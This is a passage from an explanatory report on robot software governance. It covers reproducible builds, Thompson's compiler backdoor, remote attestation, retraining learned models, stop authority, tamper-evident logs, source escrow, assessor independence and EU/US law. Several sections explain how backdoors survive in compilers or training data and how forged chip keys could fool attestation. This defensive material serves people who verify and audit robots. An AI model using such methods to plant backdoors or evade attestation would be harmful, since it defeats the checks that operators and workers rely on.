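Debian can do this because it builds its packages itself and records how. Robot software often also includes packages from public libraries, where each author builds and uploads a finished file. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) studied 34,005 packages from four such libraries, using only the information available to an outsider. Depending on the library, 53% to 87% of completed rebuilds matched the published file, counting those that differed only in details that don't affect what the program does. The most common obstacle was finding out which version of the source code the author had used.

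A body maker can avoid that obstacle by giving the assessor the exact source version, the tools and the build instructions with every release. A buyer can make this a condition of purchase and, before paying, have the assessor rebuild one release to check that the condition is met.

### Thompson's compiler

Matching fingerprints don't show that software is safe from tampering if the tools used to build it are corrupt. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a compiler (a program that turns source code into machine instructions) with two hidden additions. When it compiled the program that checks passwords, it inserted a backdoor. When it compiled a clean copy of the compiler, it inserted both additions again. Someone could then delete the additions from the source code, and they would still appear in each new compiler. An assessor who rebuilt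 a robot's software with a compiler corrupted in this way would get the same backdoor as the manufacturer, and the fingerprints would match.

*No Snake Oil* (2026), a paper on checking Python packages, names diverse double-compiling as an early countermeasure. The assessor compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If neither compiler has been tampered with and the builds are reproducible, this second result is identical to the suspect compiler as built by itself. Different authorship provides a form of failure independence here, because an attacker would have to corrupt two separate projects in compatible ways to escape detection.

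The method doesn't cover the computer the assessor runs it on. Using several assessors with different machines can reduce the risk that a compromised machine goes unnoticed, and *No Snake Oil* mentions CHAINIAC, an update system that uses collectively verified builds. For a robot, a corrupt compiler is probably a less urgent concern than a manufacturer with a valid key, because sending a bad update is far easier than rigging a compiler.

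### Is the robot running that file?

A log entry shows that the robot reported installing version 5.2, but a compromised robot could report anything. Remote attestation gives better evidence. It uses a security chip that holds a private key and a register, a small store that software can add to but can't set freely. At start-up, each program computes the fingerprint of the next program before running it and passes it to the chip. The chip updates its register:

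new value = H(old value, fingerprint of the next program)

where H is the fingerprint formula. The final value depends on every program in the sequence, and no later program can restore an earlier value.

To check a robot, an inspector sends it a fresh random number. The chip signs that number together with the register's value. The inspector checks the signature and compares the value with the one the approved programs should produce. The random number prevents the robot from replaying a response it recorded before someone changed its software. The inspector should also record each chip's public key at delivery, so that nobody can substitute an unmodified robot's response for a modified one's.

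Attestation moves trust from the body maker to the chip maker, which certifies that the signing key belongs to a real chip. If the chip maker, a thief or a government could create a certified key outside a chip, they could use an ordinary computer to produce validly signed reports about software the robot wasn't running.

A report also covers only what the start-up sequence measured. Motor drives, radio modules, batteries and LiDARs often have their own processors and firmware. The main computer could pass every check while a motor drive contained a lock like the ones Dragon Sector found in Polish trains. The register also stays the same if an attacker takes over a program after start-up. The operator should ask for a list of every part with updatable software, showing which ones the report covers. Wiring the checker directly to the safe torque off input means fewer parts can affect whether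 the motors stop.

### Learned models can't be rebuilt so easily

An assessor can fingerprint a learned model's weights like any other file, so attestation can show that the robot is running the model that passed the tests. But weights have no source code that an assessor can read and compile. The nearest equivalent to compiling is repeating the training, which needs the maker's data and about as much computing as the original training.

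Even then, retraining may give a different result. Training uses random numbers, and many processors add up their results in an order that can vary from run to run. The order matters because computers round each sum. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (1 + 10¹⁶) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while 1 + (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) gives 1. Such rounding differences are usually tiny, but training can magnify them, and a single changed bit is enough to change the fingerprint. Engineers can keep the random numbers and the order of the sums the same in every run, but this usually slows training. A perfect repetition would still reproduce any backdoor that someone had planted in the training data.

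An assessor who signs a model certifies only that this is the file they tested. For a small checker, they can certify that they read the code and that building it themselves produced the same file. If the robot keeps learning in the warehouse, the model it runs is no longer the tested file after the first change to the weights. The operator can freeze the weights between approvals, or let the model learn and rely on a checker that doesn't learn.

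### Authority to stop the robot

Requiring two approvals to stop the robot would be dangerous. Anyone standing beside it has to be able to stop it at once, without a key or permission. A stop order sent over a network does need a signature, since an attacker could otherwise halt the whole warehouse. Restarting the robot should require the operator's agreement.

Gill-Lakhowal distinguishes withdrawing a robot's authority from a fault or a hazard. Somebody may withdraw a robot's authority to act even when it is working perfectly and its next movement would be safe. That robot can put down a tote it is carrying before it stops, which a robot with a failing wrist may not be able to do. Gill-Lakhowal recommends recording how quickly the withdrawal reaches the motors, who approved the way the action ends, and what authority the robot had throughout.

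It is harder to decide whether the maker should be able to stop robots remotely. A remote stop could save lives if the maker discovers that a batch of brakes is cracking, but the maker could also abuse it. One compromise is to let the operator lift the stop after recording that it has read the maker's warning. The operator would then be responsible for what followed.

Some features that serve another purpose, such as licence checks, also let the maker stop a robot. If a robot halts unless it renews its licence on the maker's server every week, the maker can stop it by refusing the renewal. The robot will also stop if the server shuts down because the maker hasn't paid its hosting bill. Running the robot offline, as in the search for hidden locks, would also reveal this dependence, provided the trial lasts longer than any renewal period in the contract.

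### Who keeps the logs

Legally required records are of little use if the party under suspicion can edit them. A log can expose editing if each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. Suppose the operator sends the latest fingerprint to the assessor every evening. If someone later alters an entry from March, all the fingerprints from that point on change and no longer match the assessor's copies.

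The fingerprints show that somebody changed the log but can't restore the original entry, so someone else needs a full copy. The operator shouldn't have the only copy, because after an injury it may have as much to hide as the maker. The assessor or an insurer could hold a second copy, encrypted because robot logs can include pictures of workers.

The program that writes a chained log can write a false entry, and the chain will preserve it. This is another reason for operators to record remote sessions on their own equipment.

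### When Moxie's maker closed

Moxie was a $799 talking robot for children aged 5 to 10. In December 2024, its maker, Embodied, announced that it was shutting down after an investor withdrew, and that the robots would probably stop working within days. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reports that Embodied offered no refunds, and that the robot's games, jokes and conversations all required a constant connection to a cloud service. Embodied told customers that Moxie couldn't run on local processing or be used offline, according to AppleInsider's *The death of a robot designed for autistic children*.

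Owners recovered much of the robot's function. A group of former Embodied engineers wrote OpenMoxie, which replaces the company's servers with a computer in the owner's home, and OSnews reported that the company would also publish the source code. Embodied told owners in its *OpenMoxie Release* to install one last over-the-air update before the servers closed, by 30 January at the latest. Robots without that update would stop working. The company promised no support, security patches or warranty.

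DeSciL's *OpenMoxie*, the guide to one copy of the program, reports that daily missions, reading and exercises worked again, but that newer activities such as Ocean Explorer, Animal Faces and Story Maker were missing, along with the app for parents. Owners gained some control, since they could now set the robot's schedule, remove activities their child disliked and write simple conversations. They needed a computer on the same network and a paid account with OpenAI, whose services handled speech recognition and chat. They depended less on OpenAI than they had on Embodied, and they could try to change the program to remove that dependence.

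The rescue depended on luck. Embodied still had working servers, a valid way to update the robots, and former employees willing to help. If the servers had shut down in the first week, as the company had warned they might, owners would have had no official way to install the update.

Failures like that of Moxie's maker are not rare. At least 29 Chinese robotics companies have gone bankrupt, dissolved or stopped operating since 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Nearly 30 Chinese Robotics Firms Go Under in Last Two Years* (2026). A shutdown would be worse for a warehouse than for a family, because a heavy robot that loses its safety updates may still be able to move.

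### Source code in escrow

Under an escrow agreement, the maker deposits its source code with a third party, which releases it to customers if a stated event occurs, such as insolvency. Embodied's customers had to rely on the company's goodwill. Escrow would have given them a right to the code, although a dispute over whether the event had occurred could still have delayed its release.

To get a robot running again, the deposit needs to include the source code, the build tools and instructions, the model weights, the braking figures and other safety data, and the software that runs on the maker's servers. If builds are reproducible, the escrow agent can test the deposited programs with every release by building them from the source code and comparing the fingerprint with the one in the robots' logs. If the fingerprints differ, something is missing or out of date, and the maker is still around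 to fix it.

Customers also need a way to sign repairs. Depositing the maker's private key with an agent would be risky, because anyone who stole it could sign updates for every robot. A safer method is to store a reserve public key on each robot at the factory, which the robot accepts only together with the assessor's signature. The customers' new repairer can then take over the maker's role, and each repair still needs two approvals.

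### Who should have custody?

Someone has to hold the second key, the spare copies of the logs and the escrow deposit. Each possible custodian has a serious drawback.

| Custodian | Main advantage | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Knows the robot best and can repair it fastest | Can change or stop approved software alone, and may close |
| Operator | Has to live with the results of each update | Usually can't judge the code, and gains from looser limits |
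| Regulator | Can compel makers to cooperate | Can block repairs for reasons unrelated to the robot's safety |
| Independent foundation | Sells no robots and runs none | Needs steady funding, probably from the makers it is supposed to restrain |

An example of the objection to regulators arose in the United States on 28 July 2026, when the FCC, the communications regulator, added foreign-produced advanced robots to a list of equipment it considers a security risk. Under rules adopted in 2025, the listing would also have barred software changes, including security patches, to robots the FCC had already authorised. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) lifted that bar the same day for updates that reduce harm to consumers, until at least 1 January 2029. The FCC doesn't hold any robot's signing key, and it corrected the problem before it could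 do damage. But it had already needed similar waivers for drones and routers, and owners of listed robots can't be sure of receiving patches after 2028.

A foundation would avoid the maker's and operator's conflicts of interest, but it would have to pay people who can read robot code. If that took five engineers at $200,000 a year each, the annual cost per robot would be $100 for a fleet of 10,000 and $2,000 for a fleet of 500. A foundation that served several makers could spread the cost and would depend less on any one of them. It would also be a more attractive target for thieves, which is a reason to give it only one of the two keys.

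For most operators, the best arrangement is probably for the maker to hold the first key, an assessor or foundation that the maker can't dismiss to hold the second, and the operator to decide when to install updates. The regulator can set the rules and inspect the logs without holding a key. Operators with only a few robots can't negotiate this alone, but they could insist on local operation and a tested escrow deposit. These cost the maker much less and would have spared Moxie's owners most of their trouble.

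## How independent are certifiers and auditors?

Requiring an assessor to sign each update protects an operator only if the maker can't control the assessor's conclusions. Makers often pay their assessors, choose what they see, or employ them, and the standards allow more of this than the word "certified" suggests. For a stopping function as reliable as Digit's, IEC 61508 can allow one of the maker's own employees to do the assessment, as long as they weren't responsible for the work being assessed.

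### What each kind of check concludes

| Activity | What the people doing it look at | Possible conclusion about the tote robot's stopping function |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | A property they can measure | The robot stopped within 0.53 m in 300 trials |
| Inspection | An item and the requirements for it | The stopping circuit matches its specification |
| Audit | Whether staff follow the agreed procedures | Engineers reviewed every change as planned |
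| Functional safety assessment | All the evidence, including whether the requirements are right | The function reduces the risk enough for this warehouse |
| Certification | The results of the other checks | Version 5.2 meets the standard |
| Accreditation | The assessor, not the robot | This certifier is competent to judge such functions |

According to ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2025), an inspection can examine a design on paper, so an inspector may never see the robot. *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), an industry guide from the 61508 Association, explains that a functional safety audit doesn't judge whether safety has been achieved. The guide also distinguishes assessment from validation, which only confirms that a product meets its specification. A robot could therefore pass validation even if its specification overlooks kneeling workers, but a good assessment would reject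 that specification.

Accreditation is probably the easiest of these to misread, because it applies only to one kind of work by one organisation. ANAB, an American accreditation body, accredits the safety firm exida to certify products (*Certificate of Accreditation*, 2025) and, separately, to test them (*Scope of Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025:2017*, 2026). Neither document covers any particular product. IEC, which publishes the main functional safety standard, doesn't certify products.

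### One stopping function, from hazard to certificate

An assessment of the tote robot would start with its hazards. The body maker's engineers list the ways the robot could hurt someone, such as walking into a worker, dropping a tote or falling over when it stops. The assessor looks for hazards missing from the list.

The engineers then work out how reliable each safety function has to be. Suppose the robot works 4,000 hours a year and people cross its path so often that a failed stopping function will soon meet one of them. The engineers estimate that one failure in ten would cause a serious injury, because most people would step aside. If the company tolerates one such injury in 10,000 robot-years, the failure rate λ per hour has to satisfy

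λ × 4,000 × 0.1 ≤ 1/10,000

so the function may fail dangerously at most once in four million hours. That falls within level 2 of IEC 61508.

The limit depends heavily on the estimate that one in ten failures would cause an injury. If half did, the limit would be once in 20 million hours, which is level 3. The estimate may also depend on the function, since workers who have learned that the robot always stops may no longer step aside. Lundteigen's university text *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* gives a similar example, in which firefighters have a 90% chance of putting out a fire if the detectors work but only 50% if they don't. An assessor should therefore ask where each probability came from and what it assumes about the other protections.

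The next step is a specification of the safe state, the permitted response time, what happens after a fault, how the robot restarts and who may override the function. The assessor compares the design with this specification and, as part of the review, checks hardware fault tolerance, which is the number of dangerous faults a group of components can survive. Three sensors that act on a majority vote can survive one such fault. Lundteigen explains that the standard sets a minimum tolerance as well as a failure rate because engineers may calculate the rate from optimistic figures.

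In the fault tests, engineers unplug a sensor, freeze a camera image or cut one power supply, then check whether the robot still reaches its safe state in time. The assessor should choose some of the faults, because the designers will have prepared for the ones they thought of.

The safety case brings this evidence together. According to a note in IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the next edition, makers can use a safety case to show that they meet the standard. An assessor reviews it by asking what would make each claim false. For example, the claim "the robot stops before it reaches a standing person" may depend on a braking distance measured when the robot's hands were empty. The assessor would then ask for the test with a full tote.

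A safety case is of little use if nobody checks it properly. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who wrote its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had left about 40% of the hazards open. The independent adviser, a separate company, had supported the work without checking it properly.

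The assessor recommends acceptance, acceptance with conditions, or rejection. Any certificate that a certifier then issues should name the software version, the hardware and the permitted use. The assessor repeats the affected parts of the assessment after later changes, including hardware changes. For example, a gripper that is 3 kg heavier lengthens the stopping distance even though the code is the same.

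Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) warns against leaving the assessment to the end, because by then the assessors may already be embedded in the team whose work they judge. Intertek sells such assessments, but the advice is sound because an assessor who finds a wrong hazard estimate before the design starts can correct it cheaply.

### Who counts as independent?

IEC 61508 relates the assessor's independence to the danger. The current edition, from 2010, sets these minimums for assessing the design and software:

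| Safety integrity level | Minimum assessor |
|---|---|
| 1 | An independent person |
| 2 | An independent person or department |
| 3 | An independent department or organisation |
| 4 | An independent organisation |

An independent person is not directly responsible for the work under assessment but may share an office with the people who are. An independent department is separate from the departments that did the work. An independent organisation has separate management and resources, though it can belong to the same company. Where the table gives a choice, a complex or novel design calls for the more independent assessor. A walking robot that uses a learned model to detect people is both complex and novel, so its maker should use at least an independent department at level 2.

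In the tote example, changing one estimate from one in ten to one in two moved the function from level 2 to level 3. The body maker's own hazard analysis can therefore determine how independent its assessor has to be. An outsider should check that analysis even if insiders do the rest.

IEC (2026) lists the vote on the third edition as closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new edition adds an annex on levels of independence, which in the 2025 draft covered verification and validation as well as assessment and audit. But robot makers often use simpler machinery standards. Two of these, IEC 62061 and ISO 13849, don't explicitly require a functional safety assessment, according to the 61508 Association's 2019 guide.

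IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying systems and software, separates the ways in which a developer can influence an assessor. Its 2016 edition describes three kinds of independence:

- Technical independence: the assessors took no part in the development and form their own understanding of the problem.
- Managerial independence: an organisation separate from the developers decides what to examine and how, and reports its findings without pressure from them.
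- Financial independence: somebody outside the development organisation controls the assessment budget.

These distinctions cover kinds of dependence that the IEC levels can leave out. An outside firm with its own managers counts as an independent organisation under the IEC levels, but it may have no financial independence if the maker of the robot's body pays it and can replace it next year.

ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, defines a body's independence by its connections with the items it inspects. According to UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, the current edition was published on 27 March 2026, and bodies accredited under the 2012 edition have three years to move to it (*ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*). *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), a guide from Australia's accreditation body, NATA, lists the conditions for type A, the most independent type. A type A body can't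 design, make, supply, own, use or maintain the items it inspects or competing ones. It also can't belong to a company that does, or have links with such a company that could influence an inspection result.

The 2012 edition had two further types. A type B body inspected only for its own parent organisation, while a type C body could also inspect for others. The 2026 edition combines them as "type non-A". This is simpler, but a buyer can no longer tell from the type alone whether an inspector serves only its own employer or also inspects its employer's customers.

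All types must be impartial, and ISO defines impartiality as objectivity about the outcome. A body can be impartial without being independent if it keeps its conflicts of interest from affecting its work. But outsiders can check ownership and reporting lines far more easily than objectivity.

### NVIDIA's inspection lab

NVIDIA inspects its customers' use of its safety components at its Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab. NVIDIA's *Ecosystem Safety for Physical AI* calls this work "independent inspection", but ANAB's *Certificate of Accreditation* (2025) lists the lab as a "Type C (second party) body", the least independent type in the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020. NVIDIA fits the term "second party" only loosely, because a second party normally has an interest in an item as its user, while NVIDIA sells parts to the companies it inspects.

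ANAB granted the accreditation on 2 January 2025, before the publicity about it in June 2026. In June 2025, ANAB announced that it had added standards for industry, robotics and agriculture (ANAB, 2025). The certificate expires on 2 January 2027.

For robots, the June 2025 scope covers conformity with an NVIDIA application note on using its IGX computers in safety-related systems, based on IEC 61508 and ISO 13849. The lab always assesses this by reviewing documents, and the scope lists no physical tests. eWeek's *Nvidia’s New ‘Halos’ System Aims to Make Robots Safer Around Humans* (2026) misleadingly reports that robot makers can test their software at the lab before handing it to "official regulators". The accredited work is document review, and the bodies eWeek names, TÜV Rheinland and UL Solutions, are private certifiers.

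The accreditor has a reasonable case for the lab. In ANSI's *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2026), ANAB's executive director, Doug Leonard, argues that accreditation lets an evaluator demonstrate "competence and impartiality against recognized standards". Accreditation rules require the lab to look for threats to its impartiality and show how it removes or reduces them, and they forbid paying inspectors in a way that influences results. NVIDIA's engineers are also well placed to notice that a customer has wired a safety chip wrongly. *Halos signals Nvidia's bid to make safety certification the robotics gateway* (Liang, 2026) notes that NVIDIA doesn't make robots, so it isn't judging its direct competitors.

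But NVIDIA earns money when robots containing its computers reach the market, so it benefits when its customers pass. It also wrote the requirements that the lab applies. If the application note omits a hazard, a robot can follow the note and still be dangerous, and the inspectors work for the company that would have to admit the omission. No public evidence suggests that the lab has passed a product it should have failed, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if it had.

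The protection added by the separate final certification depends on which of the lab's checks the outside agency repeats. The lab's reports save time because the agency doesn't have to repeat every check. Suppose the lab and the agency each miss one serious fault in ten. If they work separately and their misses are unrelated, one fault in 100 gets past both. If the agency accepts the lab's findings without checking them, one in ten gets through.

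Agility and NVIDIA will use the lab together to check the safety software, AI components and cybersecurity of Agility's robot Digit, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Halos for Robotics to improve robot AI compute and safety*. A product that passes can be called "Halos Certified", although ISO's vocabulary reserves "certification" for statements by a third party. A warehouse that buys Digit should ask the final certifier which of the lab's conclusions it tested itself.

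### Boeing employees who approved Boeing's work

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading of the angle between the wing and the airflow.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, had delegated much of the certification to a unit of Boeing employees who acted on the FAA's behalf. A September 2020 report by the House transportation committee found that this arrangement created conflicts of interest. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the unit's members who replied had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. An international panel convened by the FAA also found signs of undue pressure, and concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS.

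The members of Boeing's unit were technically competent, but they lacked managerial and financial independence because the company they were checking controlled their careers and salaries. Congress changed part of this in December 2020 by giving the FAA a say in who joins such units and making it unlawful for a manufacturer's supervisors to interfere with their work.

Assessors with greater independence might still have missed the danger, because important information never reached the people who needed it. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during flight testing. The transportation department's inspector general found that Boeing hadn't sent certification documents describing this change to the FAA, and that key FAA certification engineers didn't know about it. The House committee also criticised Boeing for not classifying MCAS as safety-critical, a label that would have brought closer scrutiny.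 A robot maker could similarly reduce scrutiny by describing a safety function as a convenience feature.

### Implants that an outside certifier approved

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received its implants. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, and a court in Marseille convicted the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of aggravated fraud in 2013.

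PIP's certifier was TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body (an organisation that an EU state designates to assess products). It belonged to a different corporate group and had its own managers. The Court of Justice of the European Union recorded that TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never inspected its business records or ordered an inspection of the implants.

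In February 2017, the Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records. But they had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil their obligations if evidence suggested that a device might not meet the requirements. Germany's federal court then rejected the claim of the patient whose case had gone to that court, while the Paris Court of Appeal held in May 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

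PIP paid its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, so the certifier wasn't financially independent, but the courts' findings don't show that the payment influenced its approval. The lack of independent evidence was a more obvious failure. PIP knew when the auditors were coming and could prepare what they would see, even though the rules already allowed surprise visits.

Comparing sales records with purchase invoices can expose this kind of fraud. If a company sells 20,000 implants containing 300 g of gel each, it needs 6,000 kg of approved gel. If its invoices cover only 1,000 kg, even an auditor who knows nothing about silicone can see that something is wrong.

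### What a useful audit needs

Auditors need access to code, logs and incident reports, including some from sources the maker doesn't control. An auditor who reads only the maker's list of incidents can't know what the maker left out. Comparing that list with operators' own logs serves the same purpose as checking PIP's invoices.

Certifiers and auditors also need the freedom to choose tests, dates and samples. Suppose one robot in ten runs software that the assessor never approved. An auditor who picks 20 robots at random has an 88% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9²⁰). If the maker picks the 20, the chance may be zero. A contract could let the auditor arrive without notice, as long as the operator can first put the robots in a safe state.

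Payment shouldn't depend on the result, even indirectly through future business. Suppose a certifier earns $40,000 a year from a manufacturer and expects ten more years of work. Refusing a certificate could cost it $400,000. If a doubtful product has a 1% chance of causing a scandal, the scandal would have to cost the certifier more than $40 million for refusal to be more profitable. ISO/IEC 17020 forbids paying staff in a way that influences results, but it doesn't remove this pressure on the firm.

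A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing who pays auditors makes a large difference. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In results published in 2013, these auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Several changes happened together, so these results can't be attributed to the payment rule alone. Robot makers could pay into a similar fund, and an industry foundation could assign the assessors.

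The right to publish findings is harder to secure, because inspection bodies must keep what they learn confidential unless the client agrees or the law requires disclosure. A maker that receives a bad report can keep it private and hire another inspector. A purchase contract could require publication of the version tested, the conditions of use, the tests the robot failed and any access the maker refused. Source code could stay secret, and the auditor could withhold details of a security flaw until the maker fixed it.

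Assessors also have to be competent. A strict, well-funded auditor who doesn't understand balance control may approve a stop that makes a humanoid fall. Accreditation helps if its scope includes the relevant kind of work.

Assessment has to continue after the certificate is issued. The change to MCAS shows that an early judgement can become wrong while the paperwork still looks complete. The body maker should send the assessor every change, including those it considers irrelevant to safety, and the assessor should decide which ones need new tests.

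### Can outsiders know enough?

Manufacturers object, with some reason, that nobody outside the company understands the robot well enough to judge it. Engineers who have spent years on a walking robot know which joint overheats and which test once produced a strange result, and they never write much of this down. The FAA delegated certification work to Boeing partly because it couldn't employ enough specialists. A poorly informed outsider may demand useless changes or miss a fault that any of the designers would have mentioned.

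But knowledge inside a company doesn't help if the people who have it can't act on it. Boeing's engineers understood MCAS far better than the FAA did, but that didn't prevent either crash. An outside assessor can learn much of what the designers know by interviewing them, in private if necessary, without giving the manufacturer control over the decision.

Outsiders can also do some important checks with little inside knowledge. The West Virginia researchers who measured Volkswagen's emissions on the road didn't know how the software worked. Similarly, an outsider with a mannequin, a full tote and a tape measure can test whether a robot stops in time, though they may need the manufacturer's help to explain a failure.

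The objection is strongest for components that only one company understands, such as NVIDIA's safety chips. An inspection by the company's own lab is still useful there because it catches mistakes early. The outside certifier should then repeat a sample of the lab's checks, chosen without the lab's advice, and test the claims that would cause the most harm if they were wrong. If the certifier finds a serious fault that the lab missed, it should stop relying on the lab's other conclusions until it has checked them too.

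## What does the law require?

Neither European law nor the main new American restriction requires decision software to be independent of its maker. European law lets the makers of most robots assess their own products, and requires an outside certifier mainly when a safety function depends on machine learning. The American restriction depends on where a robot comes from. Some newer rules do affect what a maker can do with a robot after selling it.

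| Rule | Legal force | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Law, applies from 20 January 2027 | Whether the machine and its safety functions are safe |
| ISO 10218 | Voluntary standard | Whether an industrial robot and its workplace meet detailed safety requirements |
| FCC robot listing | In force since 28 July 2026 | Where the factory is and what the components cost |
| US connected-vehicle rule | In force, with bans starting in model year 2027 | Whether a company tied to China or Russia supplied certain software or hardware |
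| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Law, main duties apply from 11 December 2027 | Whether a connected product is secure and gets security updates |

### Software as a safety component

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. It covers most robots that companies put on the EU market, including imported ones. The maker of the robot's body has to assess the robot's risks, design it to reduce them, compile technical documents and sign a declaration that the robot meets the requirements.

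Under the regulation, software can itself be a safety component, but only if it performs a safety function, a company sells it separately, and the machine can work without it or with an ordinary part in its place. If the checker supplier in the tote example sells its stopping software to several robot makers, the supplier is legally a manufacturer and must sign its own declaration. If the body maker instead writes the same program and builds it into the robot, the body maker is responsible for it as part of the machine. The regulation therefore allows a checker from another company but doesn't require one.

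The learned model that moves the arms isn't a safety component in either case, because its job is to move totes and the robot can't work without it.

### When a notified body has to assess the robot

The European Parliament lists six categories of machinery that need third-party assessment. Four are conventional equipment, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. The other two cover systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure a safety function, whether sold separately as a component or built into a machine.

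Consider three versions of the tote robot's stopping function:

- A LiDAR measures the distance to a person and a fixed formula decides when to stop. The maker can assess this itself.
- A learned model finds people in camera images and keeps adjusting itself to the warehouse. A notified body has to assess it.
- The maker trains the same kind of model, freezes it before sale and never lets it learn in the warehouse. It is unclear whether this needs a notified body.

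The third case is uncertain because the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". On a narrow reading, the term covers only software that keeps changing itself in use. The drafting history supports this reading, because the Commission's 2021 proposal would have required outside assessment for AI systems that ensure safety functions, and the final text replaced "AI systems" with the longer phrase containing "self-evolving". The wording supports it too, since "self-evolving" would add nothing to "machine learning" if every learned model counted.

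On a broad reading, a model evolves during training, so freezing it afterwards makes no legal difference. The regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose, give this reading some support. They list opacity and dependence on data among the reasons for outside assessment, and a frozen model has both.

The narrow reading fits the wording better, but it oddly would require a notified body to assess a detector that adjusts itself slightly in the warehouse and not one that the maker retrains and replaces every night. The nightly replacements may change the detector far more. A cautious maker could use a notified body anyway, or leave the stopping function to the LiDAR and the fixed formula.

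Makers also can't yet rely on a full set of harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission has formally recognised. A product that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that, until such standards exist, makers should base their risk assessments on current technical standards and also consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

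Even when a machine needs a notified body, the body has to examine only the learning system that performs the safety function, which in the tote robot is the person detector. The body doesn't have to judge how the other learned model grips a tote, which shelf it chooses or whether it might block a fire exit. The maker has to assess those risks itself, but no outsider has to check that assessment before the robot goes on sale.

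Balance software is harder to classify. It normally keeps the robot walking, which isn't a safety function. But a humanoid can't make a controlled stop without it, so a strict assessor could count at least some of it as part of the stopping function. If that part is also self-evolving, the notified body would have much more to examine.

### How the AI rules moved into machinery law

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI that serves as a safety component of a product needing third-party assessment. Makers of some robots therefore faced two overlapping sets of requirements. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), changed this.

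EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the main technical requirements will still apply after the amendment, but directly through the Machinery Regulation instead of through the AI Act. The Commission has to add them to the Regulation through a delegated act, a detailed rule that it adopts under powers given to it by a law. The new requirements should apply by 2 August 2028.

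Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) summarises what the delegated act must reflect:

- risk management
- rules on training data and its governance
- technical documentation
- quality management
- monitoring after sale
- reporting of serious incidents

Until AI-specific machinery standards exist, makers can use harmonised standards written for the AI Act to show that they meet the corresponding machinery requirements. The Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027, so its general safety requirements may apply for about 18 months before the new AI provisions do.

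The delegated act may not settle the question about frozen models, because it will change the annex that sets out what machinery must do, while a different annex lists the machinery that needs a notified body.

Some of the new duties could also keep robots more closely connected to their makers. A maker that has to monitor its AI after sale needs data from robots in use, and the easiest way to get it is a permanent connection. But the duty doesn't require remote control, so the operator could instead send the maker a weekly file of stops, errors and near misses over a link that can't carry commands back.

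### Standards that are not law

A manufacturer can legally sell a robot in the EU without following any particular standard, as long as it can show another way that the robot meets the regulation. In the United States, OSHA has no regulation specific to robots, but employers have a general duty to protect workers from recognised hazards, and inspectors can use an industry standard as evidence that a hazard was recognised. A purchase contract can also make a standard binding on the seller.

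ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. ISO published the current edition in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the finished installation, including the tools, workpieces and surrounding space. Part 2 now includes the contact limits from ISO/TS 15066. The new edition also has cybersecurity requirements, but only where security affects safety. The standard doesn't cover consumer or medical robots.

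ISO 10218 grew out of experience with arms fixed to a stable base, so it doesn't fully deal with a robot that falls over when the power goes off. ISO is drafting ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively, whether on legs or wheels. Manufacturers can follow the draft voluntarily, but no robot can be certified to the standard until it is finished. A buyer who sees a humanoid advertised as "ISO-certified" should ask which standard the certificate names and whether it covers walking.

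China's industry ministry is developing a national standards system for humanoid robots and embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through a physical body. The 2026 edition divides the standards into six areas, one of which covers safety and ethics. The others range from components and computing to complete robots and their uses. The system is a plan for standards and does not itself ban unsafe humanoids. Chinese national standards can be mandatory or recommended, so whether a maker has to follow one depends on how the authorities issue it.

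### The American listing of foreign robots

The FCC's July 2026 restriction works through its security list, the Covered List. In a fact sheet, the FCC (2026) explains that equipment on the list can't get a new authorisation, which most electronic devices need before a company can import, market or sell them. People can keep using robots they already own, and shops can keep selling models that the FCC has already authorised. The listing doesn't restrict purchases by the federal government.

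Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* reproduces the definition of the robots covered. To count, a robot has to move on the ground, operate at a distance from a human, and weigh more than 4.4 pounds, or about 2 kg, including any docking station. It also needs three components:

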